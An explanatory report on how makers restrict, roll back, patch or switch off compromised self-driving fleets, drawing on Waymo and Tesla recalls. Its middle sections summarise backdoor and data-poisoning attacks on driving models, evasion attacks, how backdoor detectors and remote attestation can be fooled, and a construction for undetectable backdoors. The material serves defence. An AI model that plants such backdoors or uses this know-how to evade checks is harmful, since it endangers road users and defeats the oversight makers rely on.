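# Patching, rolling back or switching off a compromised self-driving fleet

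## What it means to fix a compromised driving fleet

A self-driving fleet is a group of vehicles that run the same driving software, which one company usually supplies and updates. The core of that software is a driving model, a set of trained neural networks that turn sensor data into a driving plan or directly into steering, braking and acceleration. The model is compromised when its maker can no longer trust it to drive as intended. This can result from a defect, tampering with the model or its training data, or an attacker's control of the vehicle or its update channel. The usual fix is an over-the-air update, which is software sent to the vehicle over a wireless network, without a workshop visit.

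A fault in a driving model is present in every car that runs it, unlike a worn brake hose, which fails on one car at a time. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, based on one media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus. The opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident and no crashes. NHTSA still judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

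A bad fix spreads in the same way. That same month, an over-the-air release for Jeep's plug-in hybrid Wranglers left two onboard computers unable to communicate properly, so a car could lose drive power while moving. Jeep's maker recalled 24,238 vehicles, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The earliest customer records date from 10 October, and by 14 October NHTSA had more than 200 complaints. The maker knew of no crashes or injuries. The fault did not involve a driving model, but driving models reach cars by the same kind of route.

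### What is on the vehicle

Older self-driving systems are modular, with separate parts that detect objects, predict how they will move, plan a path and work the controls. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with end-to-end models, which are trained as a whole to turn sensor input into driving actions. Modular systems are easier to inspect, but errors build up as each part passes its output to the next. Many recent designs combine the two approaches, keeping recognisable stages but training them together. Tesla moved its city driving to an end-to-end network during 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported that it replaced the hand-written rules for highways at the end of September that year.

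An engineer can find and rewrite a faulty rule, but a faulty behavior in a neural network is spread over many learned numbers, called weights. Engineers usually change it with more training, which may change other behaviors too.

Waymo's model is one of the in-between designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and a second, slower one that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The full-size models are too big to run on a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate the large "teacher" models and puts the students in the cars. A fault in a car's model may therefore have entered much earlier in training. The simulator and automated critic that Waymo uses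 to test its driver are built on the same base model, so a fault in that model could in principle affect the tests too.

The driving model is one part of a larger system. Conventional code starts it, feeds it data and carries out its commands. Calibration files record where each sensor on that particular car is mounted and pointing. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking that works separately from the model. Waymo adds detailed maps, which it treats as one more input, and a separate onboard layer that checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That layer can block a dangerous path even when the model is at fault. But it also relies on AI, and an update can change it, so it could be compromised too.

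An over-the-air update can replace any of these parts, including the weights, the code, the map or a single setting. The maker builds a package, often containing only the differences between the old files and the new ones. A communications unit in the car downloads the package, and the car checks that it is genuine. Once the car is parked, its computers install the new files and then verify that the affected systems are intact. The parts have to match, because a model trained with one sensor layout or map format may drive badly with another.

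### Driver assistance and automated driving

What a maker can safely do to a compromised model depends on whether a human is driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, separates driver assistance from automated driving using levels defined by the engineering body SAE. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human must stay fully engaged. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, though Levels 3 and 4 do so only under certain conditions. At Level 3, a human must still take over when prompted. At Level 4, where Waymo operates, no one has to be ready to take over, and the people on board are passengers.

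A Level 4 car whose driving system is switched off in traffic becomes an obstacle, possibly with passengers inside, whereas a Level 2 car still has a driver and can be driven normally. In spring 2026, an outage in Wuhan affected at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu, and many of them stopped in the middle of the road. Local police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That does not necessarily mean the driving model failed, but the cause made little difference to the traffic behind the stopped cars.

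### Four kinds of compromise

The most common problem is a defect, meaning that the model drives wrongly without anyone intending it to. A defect may have been there from the start, or it may be a regression, where the new version mishandles a situation that the old one handled correctly. The school-bus case was a regression. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced it to a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

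Tampering happens before the model reaches the road, when an attacker alters the training data or the finished weights. The altered model may drive worse in general, or it may drive normally except when a chosen trigger, such as a particular sticker on a sign, sets off a hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

An attacker can also exploit a weakness the model already has, without changing the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, calls this evasion. It cites altered images that made vision systems read stop signs as speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Evasion and a backdoor can look identical to an observer, since in both cases an odd object makes the car misbehave, but they need different fixes. Rolling back to a version from before the backdoor was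 planted removes it, but rolling back won't fix a natural weakness if older versions share it, as they probably do.

Finally, an attacker may take control of the vehicle's computers or the channel the maker uses to update them. The car can then be unsafe even if its driving model is flawless, because the attacker can override the model's commands or install a different model. Sending a better model does not help while the attacker has this access.

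### Four remedies

Restriction leaves the model in use but bars it from certain roads, weather, times or functions. It is often the quickest remedy because it doesn't require changing the model. When an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company used weather controls and map changes the same day to bar its fleet from places and conditions where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

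Blanking remotely disables or erases the driving model, so the vehicle can no longer drive itself. It requires the least knowledge of the cause but disrupts service the most. A car with no one in the driver's seat must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop preferably out of traffic, before it is blanked.

Rollback returns vehicles to an earlier software version, ideally the most recent one believed free of the compromise (the "last known good" version). The car usually receives it as another update. After the Jeep failure, The Drive gave owners of the same model opposite advice, depending on which software their car had. It advised owners whose cars were misbehaving to accept the next update, which should restore the previous software, and everyone else to defer all updates.

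A patch is a new version of the software meant to remove the compromise. It is the only lasting fix for most defects, but also the slowest, because somebody has to find the cause, change the model and test the result.

| | Restriction | Blanking | Rollback | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect or regression | Good first step if the fault belongs to a known place, time or type of weather | For a grave fault that could appear anywhere | Good for a regression; no use if the fault was always there | The usual lasting cure |
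| Tampered model or training data | Weak, as the trigger may be unknown | Safest choice until a clean version exists | Good if the earlier version predates the tampering | Retraining from data and base models known to be clean |
| Weakness an attacker can trigger | Helps if the attack is local or affects one function | For severe attacks already under way | Seldom helps | Needed, though a variant of the attack may still work |
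| Captured vehicle or update channel | Unreliable, as the attacker may block or undo the order | Unreliable for the same reason, unless someone can reach the car physically | Only after the maker regains control | Must close the way in before it replaces the model |
| What it needs in order to work | Knowledge of where the fault appears; a limit the maker can set remotely | A safe way to stop, or a driver to take over | A trusted stored version, with matching code and maps | A known cause, time to test, a channel the maker controls |

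Only the row on defects has much public experience behind it. The rest follows from how the remedies work.

A company can also combine these remedies. In May 2026, after seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes under construction, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a patch. It began installing the patch on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

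### Who owns the cars

That recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. A company committee could decide to keep them off the freeway, and Waymo could update them without notifying customers or getting their consent. Every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June, 13 days after the first car received it. But these cars have no driver to correct the model if it fails on the road, so Waymo has to handle failures through the vehicle's own stopping behaviour and the company's remote staff.

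Tesla's recall of December 2023 was more than 500 times larger, covering 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, the steering feature of the Autopilot driver-assistance package. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla described the driver as the operator of the vehicle, responsible for its movement at all times. A driver who distrusts Autosteer can stop using it at once, which no Waymo passenger can do with the software driving the car. But the driver is a fallback only while watching the road, and the recall was issued because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy added alerts and checks on the driver and did not change how the model drove.

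Private ownership also slows the fix, because Tesla decides when to send an update but the owner has a say in when it is installed. According to *Software Updates*, a page of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, the car downloads the software, usually over Wi-Fi, and the owner then starts the installation, schedules it, or lets the car install updates automatically at 2 a.m. The car must be in Park, and some installations take about half an hour or longer. An owner who keeps putting off the update may lose some features, but the old software stays on the car in the meantime. Tesla states that owners cannot revert to an earlier version, so any rollback would have to come from Tesla. By the first quarterly report after the recall, in May 2024, about 1.82 million of the 2.03 million cars had the remedy, according to completion figures from NHTSA (2025).

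The two fleets also differ in how uniform they are. Tesla's recall covered cars built over eleven years, and the controls it added varied with each car's hardware. Fixing one fault in such a mixed fleet may require several patches, each with its own tests.

### What defects can teach about attacks

Almost all public cases of fleet-wide fixes to driving software involve defects. Research on attacks comes mostly from experiments, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary design flaws from their taxonomy. Anyone planning for an attack on a fleet therefore has to rely on lessons from the defect cases, and some of those lessons will not apply.

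A patch against a backdoor is downloaded and installed in a parked car like any other, and it depends on the same reluctant owners, so the times above are a fair guide to how long a fix takes when nobody obstructs it. Like any other fix, it may also not work. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus remedy had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

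Mileage does not predict incidents from a backdoor the way it does for a defect. A defect turns up at some rate as the cars drive, which is why NHTSA could infer more school-bus incidents from one report and two million miles a week. A backdoor may cause no incidents over those miles and then act in many cars on the same afternoon. An attacker can also adapt to the response, unlike a flooded road that leads Waymo to restrict its cars. An attacker who learns of a restriction can move to another road, and one who studies a patch can look for what it missed.

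A maker fixing a defect also assumes that its commands reach the cars and that the cars accept commands from no one else. This was true in every Waymo and Tesla recall described here. After an attack, both assumptions are among the first things to check, because all four remedies are usually sent over the same channel.

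## Finding what is compromised and which vehicles carry it

A fleet's maker usually learns of a fault from a crash report, a bystander's video or an odd pattern in its own data. None of these shows whether the cause is the driving model, another part of the car or an attacker. Before anyone can repair the model, engineers have to save the evidence, reproduce the fault, find the version that introduced it and list the cars that have it. This can take days, so the maker may have to restrict the fleet before they finish.

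### The first hours

Engineers should copy the logs before they change anything, because an update or a restart can overwrite them. They need the sensor data, the model's output, the commands sent to the steering and brakes, and the versions of everything installed. They also need the logs from the maker's update and training servers, since an attacker may have got in through them. Engineers should keep at least one affected car unchanged and disconnected from the network so that they can examine it by hand.

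Engineers next try to reproduce the fault by feeding the recorded sensor data to the same version of the model, on the same type of computer, and comparing the result with the output in the car's log. If both are wrong in the same way, the fault lies in the model or in the data it received. If the new output is correct but the logged one is wrong, the car may have been running a different file, or its computer may have malfunctioned. If the logged output was right and the car still did the wrong thing, something changed the command after it left the model. A recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different move, so engineers need a simulator to test that.

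Engineers then run the same recording through older releases to find the first one that fails. They start with the middle release. If it fails, the fault began there or earlier, so they can skip the later ones. Halving the range this way finds the first bad release out of 32 in about five tests. This only works if the fault stayed in every release after it appeared, as a regression normally does. If the oldest release also fails, rolling back won't help.

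### Listing the cars

An attacker can replace a model file without changing its version number, so the inventory should record a cryptographic hash of each car's model file, along with the version number and the car's hardware, sensor layout, map and settings. The hash is a short string computed from the file itself. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The inventory should also list any older version the car keeps as a backup, because a failed update could bring that version back into use.

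Suppose a maker finds a fault in release 40, which its records show on 3,000 cars. Of these, 2,950 report the expected hash for the model file, 12 report a different one and 38 have not reported for a week. The 2,950 carry the faulty model. The 12 carry something unknown, perhaps a damaged download or an altered file, and the maker needs to check each car. The 38 stay on the affected list until they report. In a fleet with several generations of hardware, each may have its own model file and so its own expected hash.

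These reports are only as trustworthy as the software that sends them. Remote attestation lets a vehicle prove which software it is running. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes the method for devices in general. A server sends the device a random number. The device measures its firmware, software and configuration, normally by hashing them, and signs the measurements together with the random number. The server checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. Because the number is new each time, the device cannot pass by resending an old answer.

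The car's ordinary software must not have access to the signing key. Many cars have ARM processors with TrustZone, a hardware feature that isolates protected programs and can store keys, according to *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026). The small control computers in a car typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too little time to check a signature over all their firmware. The computer that runs the driving model may have longer to start, but it has a much larger file to check.

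A compromised vehicle can still mislead its maker. If ordinary software takes the measurements, an attacker who controls that software can send the expected hash. Protected hardware makes this much harder, but a measurement taken at start-up will miss later changes in memory. It also covers only the files on its list, so an attacker could leave the model unchanged and alter the camera feed, the calibration file or the commands sent to the brakes. Location, mileage and event logs may not be part of the signed answer, so a car could pass attestation while sending false logs. A car can also stop answering, and the maker can't tell this from a lost signal in an underground car park. If the maker suspects that an attacker controls its vehicles, it should bring in a sample and read their storage directly.

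### Telling a defect from tampering

Engineers can narrow down the cause with two comparisons. They first compare the model file on the car with the original that the maker approved and digitally signed for release. Both files must be in their final form, because makers often compress a model before installing it, which changes its hash. Engineers then compare the signed original with its training record.

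| What engineers find | Most likely explanation | What they still have to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A few cars differ from the signed original, each in its own way | Damaged downloads or storage | Attacks on individual cars |
| Many cars share the same wrong hash | A replaced file, or a mix-up between releases | A mistake in the maker's own list of hashes |
| The cars match the original, but the original does not match its training record | Tampering before signing, or poor record-keeping | An authorised change that nobody recorded |
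| Everything matches, and the fault appears in ordinary driving | A defect | Poisoned data that made the model worse in general |
| Everything matches, and the fault needs an unusual object or event | A natural weakness or a backdoor | An attack on the sensors |

A matching hash shows that the model has not changed since the maker signed it, but poisoned training data could have compromised the model before then.

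The training record, also called a provenance record, should list the datasets, the people or companies that labelled them, any model that training started from, the code, the settings and the random numbers used. Each item needs a hash and a signature from whoever added it. Engineers can then check that nobody has altered the stored data since it was signed, and that the training run used only the listed items. They can also repeat the training, although large runs rarely produce exactly the same weights.

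Even a complete record can't show that the data were clean when they arrived. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks*, note that outside companies or crowdworkers labelled several well-known driving datasets, and they consider a malicious labeller a realistic attacker. An attacker could also intercept data while the maker is collecting it, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Later processing may not remove the poisoning. A common way to enlarge a dataset is to generate extra training examples from existing ones. Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, did this with a neural network and poisoned 3D scans, and found that the poisoning spread to the new examples.

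The record still helps when one supplier comes under suspicion, because it shows which models used that supplier's labels and how many each model used. In some cases, that number can be used to limit the estimate of how much harm the labels could have done. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the steering error that a given number of poisoned labels could cause in a small network that predicts steering angles from camera images. The limit becomes weaker as the number of poisoned labels grows, and the experiment covered only poisoning during retraining of the network's last layers.

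An attack can also leave every file and record clean. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of one car and used changing images to lead the self-driving car behind it to a destination they chose, without altering that car's driving model. They succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in simulation and also tested the method on a small-scale car. The images worked on two different driving models, which suggests a way to tell such a weakness from a backdoor. Engineers can play the suspicious recording to a model trained separately, without the suspect data. If that model also fails, the cause is probably a natural weakness.

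### Backdoors in driving models

Ordinary tests rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they measure only the model's normal driving.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on a driving system in which one network predicts the next few camera frames and a second uses that prediction to plan a path. The training set held 28,130 short clips, and altered clips made up 5% of what the first network saw in each pass. From the altered clips, it learned to leave delivery riders in yellow helmets out of its predictions. The researchers did not alter the second network's training data. When such a rider was visible in every input frame, the rider vanished from the prediction and the planner kept going in 86.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a model trained on clean data. In clips without the rider, the compromised system's planned paths were slightly more accurate than the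 clean system's, so a test of normal driving would not have exposed the attack.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers list only 28 validation clips with the trigger for this setting. They also found that objects resembling the trigger could set off the backdoor. A rider in blue did so 24.6% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31.4%. This could help an investigator, since a real fleet might log unexplained failures around similar objects before the attacker used the trigger.

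Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving via Graffiti and Cross-Lingual*, attacked a driving model that takes both camera images and written instructions. The trigger was a certain kind of graffiti combined with an instruction in another language. With 2.5% to 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked about 87% of the time on the smaller version of the model and 90% on the larger. False activations were at or near zero, and most scores on normal tasks went up. However, an attacker on the street would need some control over the instructions as well as the graffiti.

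The trigger can be the movement of other cars rather than an object. Chen, Feng and their co-authors tested five driving agents in a simulator, using triggers such as two cars overtaking at the same time, which could make the victim swerve left. An investigator who searched the camera images for a strange sticker would find nothing, because each car in the scene looks normal.

None of these three experiments used a real vehicle, but some earlier work on lane detection included physical tests. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports tests on physical vehicles, and *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) describes a small robot car that left its lane indoors at 1 km/h. These experiments show that driving models can learn backdoors from poisoned data, but not how reliably a backdoor would work in a commercial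 car with several types of sensor and a separate safety layer.

### How well detectors work

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a large public test of backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors. Early rounds used pictures of traffic signs on street backgrounds, but no round included a complete driving model, so the detectors' scores are only a rough guide to how well they would work on a fleet.

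The most successful approach was to search for the trigger. A program adjusts a small patch on ordinary images until the patch reliably makes the model give a wrong answer. If a very small patch is enough, the model is suspect. TrojAI scored detectors by how often they would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the first four image rounds, the best trigger searches scored between 0.91 and 0.93, while another team's search scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds. The method needs a lot of computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, which doesn't hold for triggers such as a colour tint over the whole image or two cars overtaking.

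Other detectors inspect the model's internals. Some look for unusual statistics in the weights, which is fast but works less well on large models and needs similar models for comparison. Others examine activations, the values a network computes as it processes an input. In TrojAI's tests on language models, simple classifiers trained on activations had a median score of 0.993. But their training data included inputs with the trigger, so this method is more useful for recognising a known trigger than for finding an unknown one.

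A third approach compares models. One TrojAI method trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then looked for statistical differences between them. A fleet's maker can also compare a suspect release with an earlier one by running both on the same recordings and examining every disagreement. This is a good way to find regressions, but it will find a backdoor only if the recordings include the trigger or something close to it.

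False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI. Some clean models had "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that behave much like backdoors. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports that a detector tested on 10 clean and 10 poisoned networks had, at one setting, a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 50%. If one driving release in a hundred had a backdoor and a detector had the same error rates, an alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1% to just under 2%, and a clean result would lower it to about 0.1%. Such an alarm is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence of an attack on its own.

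Detectors can also fail on backdoors unlike the ones they were built for. Reese and colleagues took four language-model detectors with perfect scores and tested them on models whose triggers worked less reliably. In the worst case, the score fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors' scores fell only slightly. An attacker targeting thousands of cars might be satisfied with a trigger that works only sometimes.

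### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company returns a classifier with a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. No test that runs in a reasonable time can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

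Their first result applies to a customer who can only give the model inputs and see its answers. The company adds a check to the model that changes its answer when an input contains a valid digital signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and can be used to build digital signatures. The method works for any classifier, but the researchers did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's weights.

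The second result is stronger, because the customer can inspect all the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. The main example classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big),$$

where the values $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest company draws the random values from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers assume to be hard. The company can use the right data and the right algorithm and cheat only in its choice of random numbers.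 That is why a training record should include them, and ideally the maker would generate them itself.

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. A driving model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also think that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable. The theorem matters most to a fleet maker when it buys a trained model from another company, because no number of passed tests can prove that the model is clean.

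A later reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker can plant a backdoor only if the training process learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In tests on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was built to be unlearnable.

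This is consistent with the 2022 theorem, which assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko notes that the new proof does not cover backdoors written directly into a model's weights, like the one hidden by Draguns and colleagues (2024). The proof also covers only working out the trigger rule once the defender has examples of it, not noticing the backdoor before then. Getting enough examples could be a serious obstacle. The *BadDreamer* training set had 2,613 altered clips, whereas a maker investigating a first crash may have a single recording. Engineers can look for similar scenes in the fleet's saved logs or use trigger search to produce more examples. In one set of Kaneko's experiments, trigger search was enough to recover rules of moderate complexity.

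## Restricting, stopping or blanking the driving model

Writing and testing a patch can take weeks, and the maker has to decide what the cars should do in the meantime. The maker can limit where the model drives, switch off one of its functions, end the service, stop cars that are already moving, or erase the model. The more severe measures work against more kinds of fault but also do more harm.

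| Measure | Car with a supervising driver | Car with no driver |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude certain roads or weather | The feature will not switch on there, so the driver drives | The car takes another route, or the company turns down the trip |
| Switch off one function | The driver does that part of the work | The car has to manage without it |
| Refuse new trips | The feature works until the end of the drive and then stays off | The car drops off its passengers and goes to a depot |
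| Stop moving cars | The car tells the driver to take over, and slows to a stop if nobody responds | The car pulls over, or stops in its lane if it cannot |
| Erase the model | The car can still be driven by hand, perhaps without some safety features | The car stays where it is until someone moves it |

A car with no steering wheel or pedals is the hardest to deal with after a stop, because a police officer cannot drive it out of the way.

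### Excluding roads and weather

Waymo restricted its fleet on 20 April 2026 after an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car had detected the water and slowed down but still drove in, and the flood washed it into a creek. According to Waymo's filing with the regulator, NHTSA, new map and weather limits covered all 3,791 affected cars that day, four days before the company's safety board decided on a recall. The limits did not fix the fault in the driving model. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the final remedy.

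Earlier that month, another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the same city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

The restriction did not keep the cars out of floodwater. During storms in Atlanta on 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The same day, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) got stuck three times in one Waymo ride, which took two and a half hours instead of 20 minutes. The first time, the car had pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. It later drove onto a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo told the newspaper that one car in the city had needed recovery and "a handful" of others had been held up for a time.

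By 21 May Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service had been closed to riders since late April. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also lists Nashville.

Waymo said the Atlanta flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert, one of the signals it uses to decide when to restrict its cars. The restriction also covered only faster roads, which left out other places that can flood, such as a church car park. A burst water main can flood a street without any weather warning, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to that. Planned roadworks are easier to exclude because a company can find out about them in advance. In its recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo told NHTSA that it had improved how it identified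 planned zones and had given remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one.

San Francisco flooded on 18 November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still came to a standstill in flooded streets, according to the mayor, cited in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Remote staff needed half an hour to move one car with a passenger into the right-hand lane. It isn't clear whether the five cars drove into the water or stopped when they reached it. Stopping would be safer for the passengers but would still block the road.

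Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m. (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). California had barred its cars from freeways less than a week earlier. Suspending all service before the rain loses more rides than excluding some roads, but Waymo doesn't have to predict which streets will flood.

### Switching off one function

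In a 2020 software release, Tesla gave some cars with the trial version of its Full Self-Driving package a "rolling stop", which let them drive through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It worked only if the driver had turned it on, all the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, and the car had a good view and detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* announced an over-the-air update that would remove the function, starting in early February 2022. The update left the rest of the package in place. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the rolling stop.

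The list of conditions suggests that ordinary code decided when a rolling stop was allowed, so Tesla could remove the rolling stop without retraining anything. An end-to-end model might roll through stop signs because the human drivers in its training data did, and then there would be no setting to change. Engineers could add a separate check that forces a full stop at every stop sign, but it would have to recognise the signs reliably and work with the model's own braking. Such a check is much easier to build before anyone needs it.

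If a car has a driver, the driver can take over any function that is switched off, as long as the car clearly shows which ones are off. In a driverless car, the company can switch off only functions that the car doesn't need to drive safely. A robotaxi can avoid left turns across traffic by taking a longer route, but it can't drive safely without recognising pedestrians. Sometimes the faulty function is a safety feature, as in 2021, when Tesla temporarily disabled automatic emergency braking on some cars because it was braking for no reason.

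### Refusing new trips

When a company cannot tell where a fault will appear, it can let each car finish its current trip and then take it out of service. This is likely to hurt few people, though the company loses business and some riders need other transport. With driver assistance, the maker can leave the feature on until the car is next parked and then disable it.

The cars still need somewhere to go. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's depots lost power too. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after the city's fireworks, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Sending a whole fleet back to its depots at a busy hour could strand cars in the same way.

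A company can also keep its cars driving without passengers. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) reports that Waymo did this in San Antonio after the April flood. Driving empty protects riders and lets the company gather data, but pedestrians and other drivers face the same risk as before.

Deciding when to end a pause is often hard. Waymo reopened in Atlanta the week after the flood, and a personal injury lawyer told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that this was premature. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told Transport Topics that pausing was the right short-term response, but a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

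### Stopping cars that are moving

If even finishing the current trips is too dangerous, the company has to bring the cars to a minimal risk condition. To stop well, a car has to find a gap, cross a lane and choose a place that isn't a junction, a railway crossing or a flooded car park. If the compromised model has to do this, the stop is only as safe as the model. A separate backup system can take over, but it is usually simpler and may only be able to brake the car in its lane with the hazard lights on.

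That kind of stop may not qualify as a minimal risk condition. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of the term needs a lower limit. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify it as Level 3, since it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

Pulling over can also do harm. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Cruise grounded its driverless fleet after regulators withdrew its permit, and it eventually shut down (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). A car that has just hit something should usually stay where it is, so a fleet-wide order to pull over needs an exception for such cars.

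Many of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped at once during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, although the driving model had no fault that called for a recall. Nearly a third of the city lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many cars asked that the answers came late.

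Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission detailed figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, though Waymo thinks some were ordinary traffic delays. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, at most 63 stops. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, also reports 63 retrievals in its account of a city hearing. It says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.

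According to the same account, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Confirmation requests surged at about 5 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit (2026), and Waymo suspended service about nine minutes later. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request confirmation less often.

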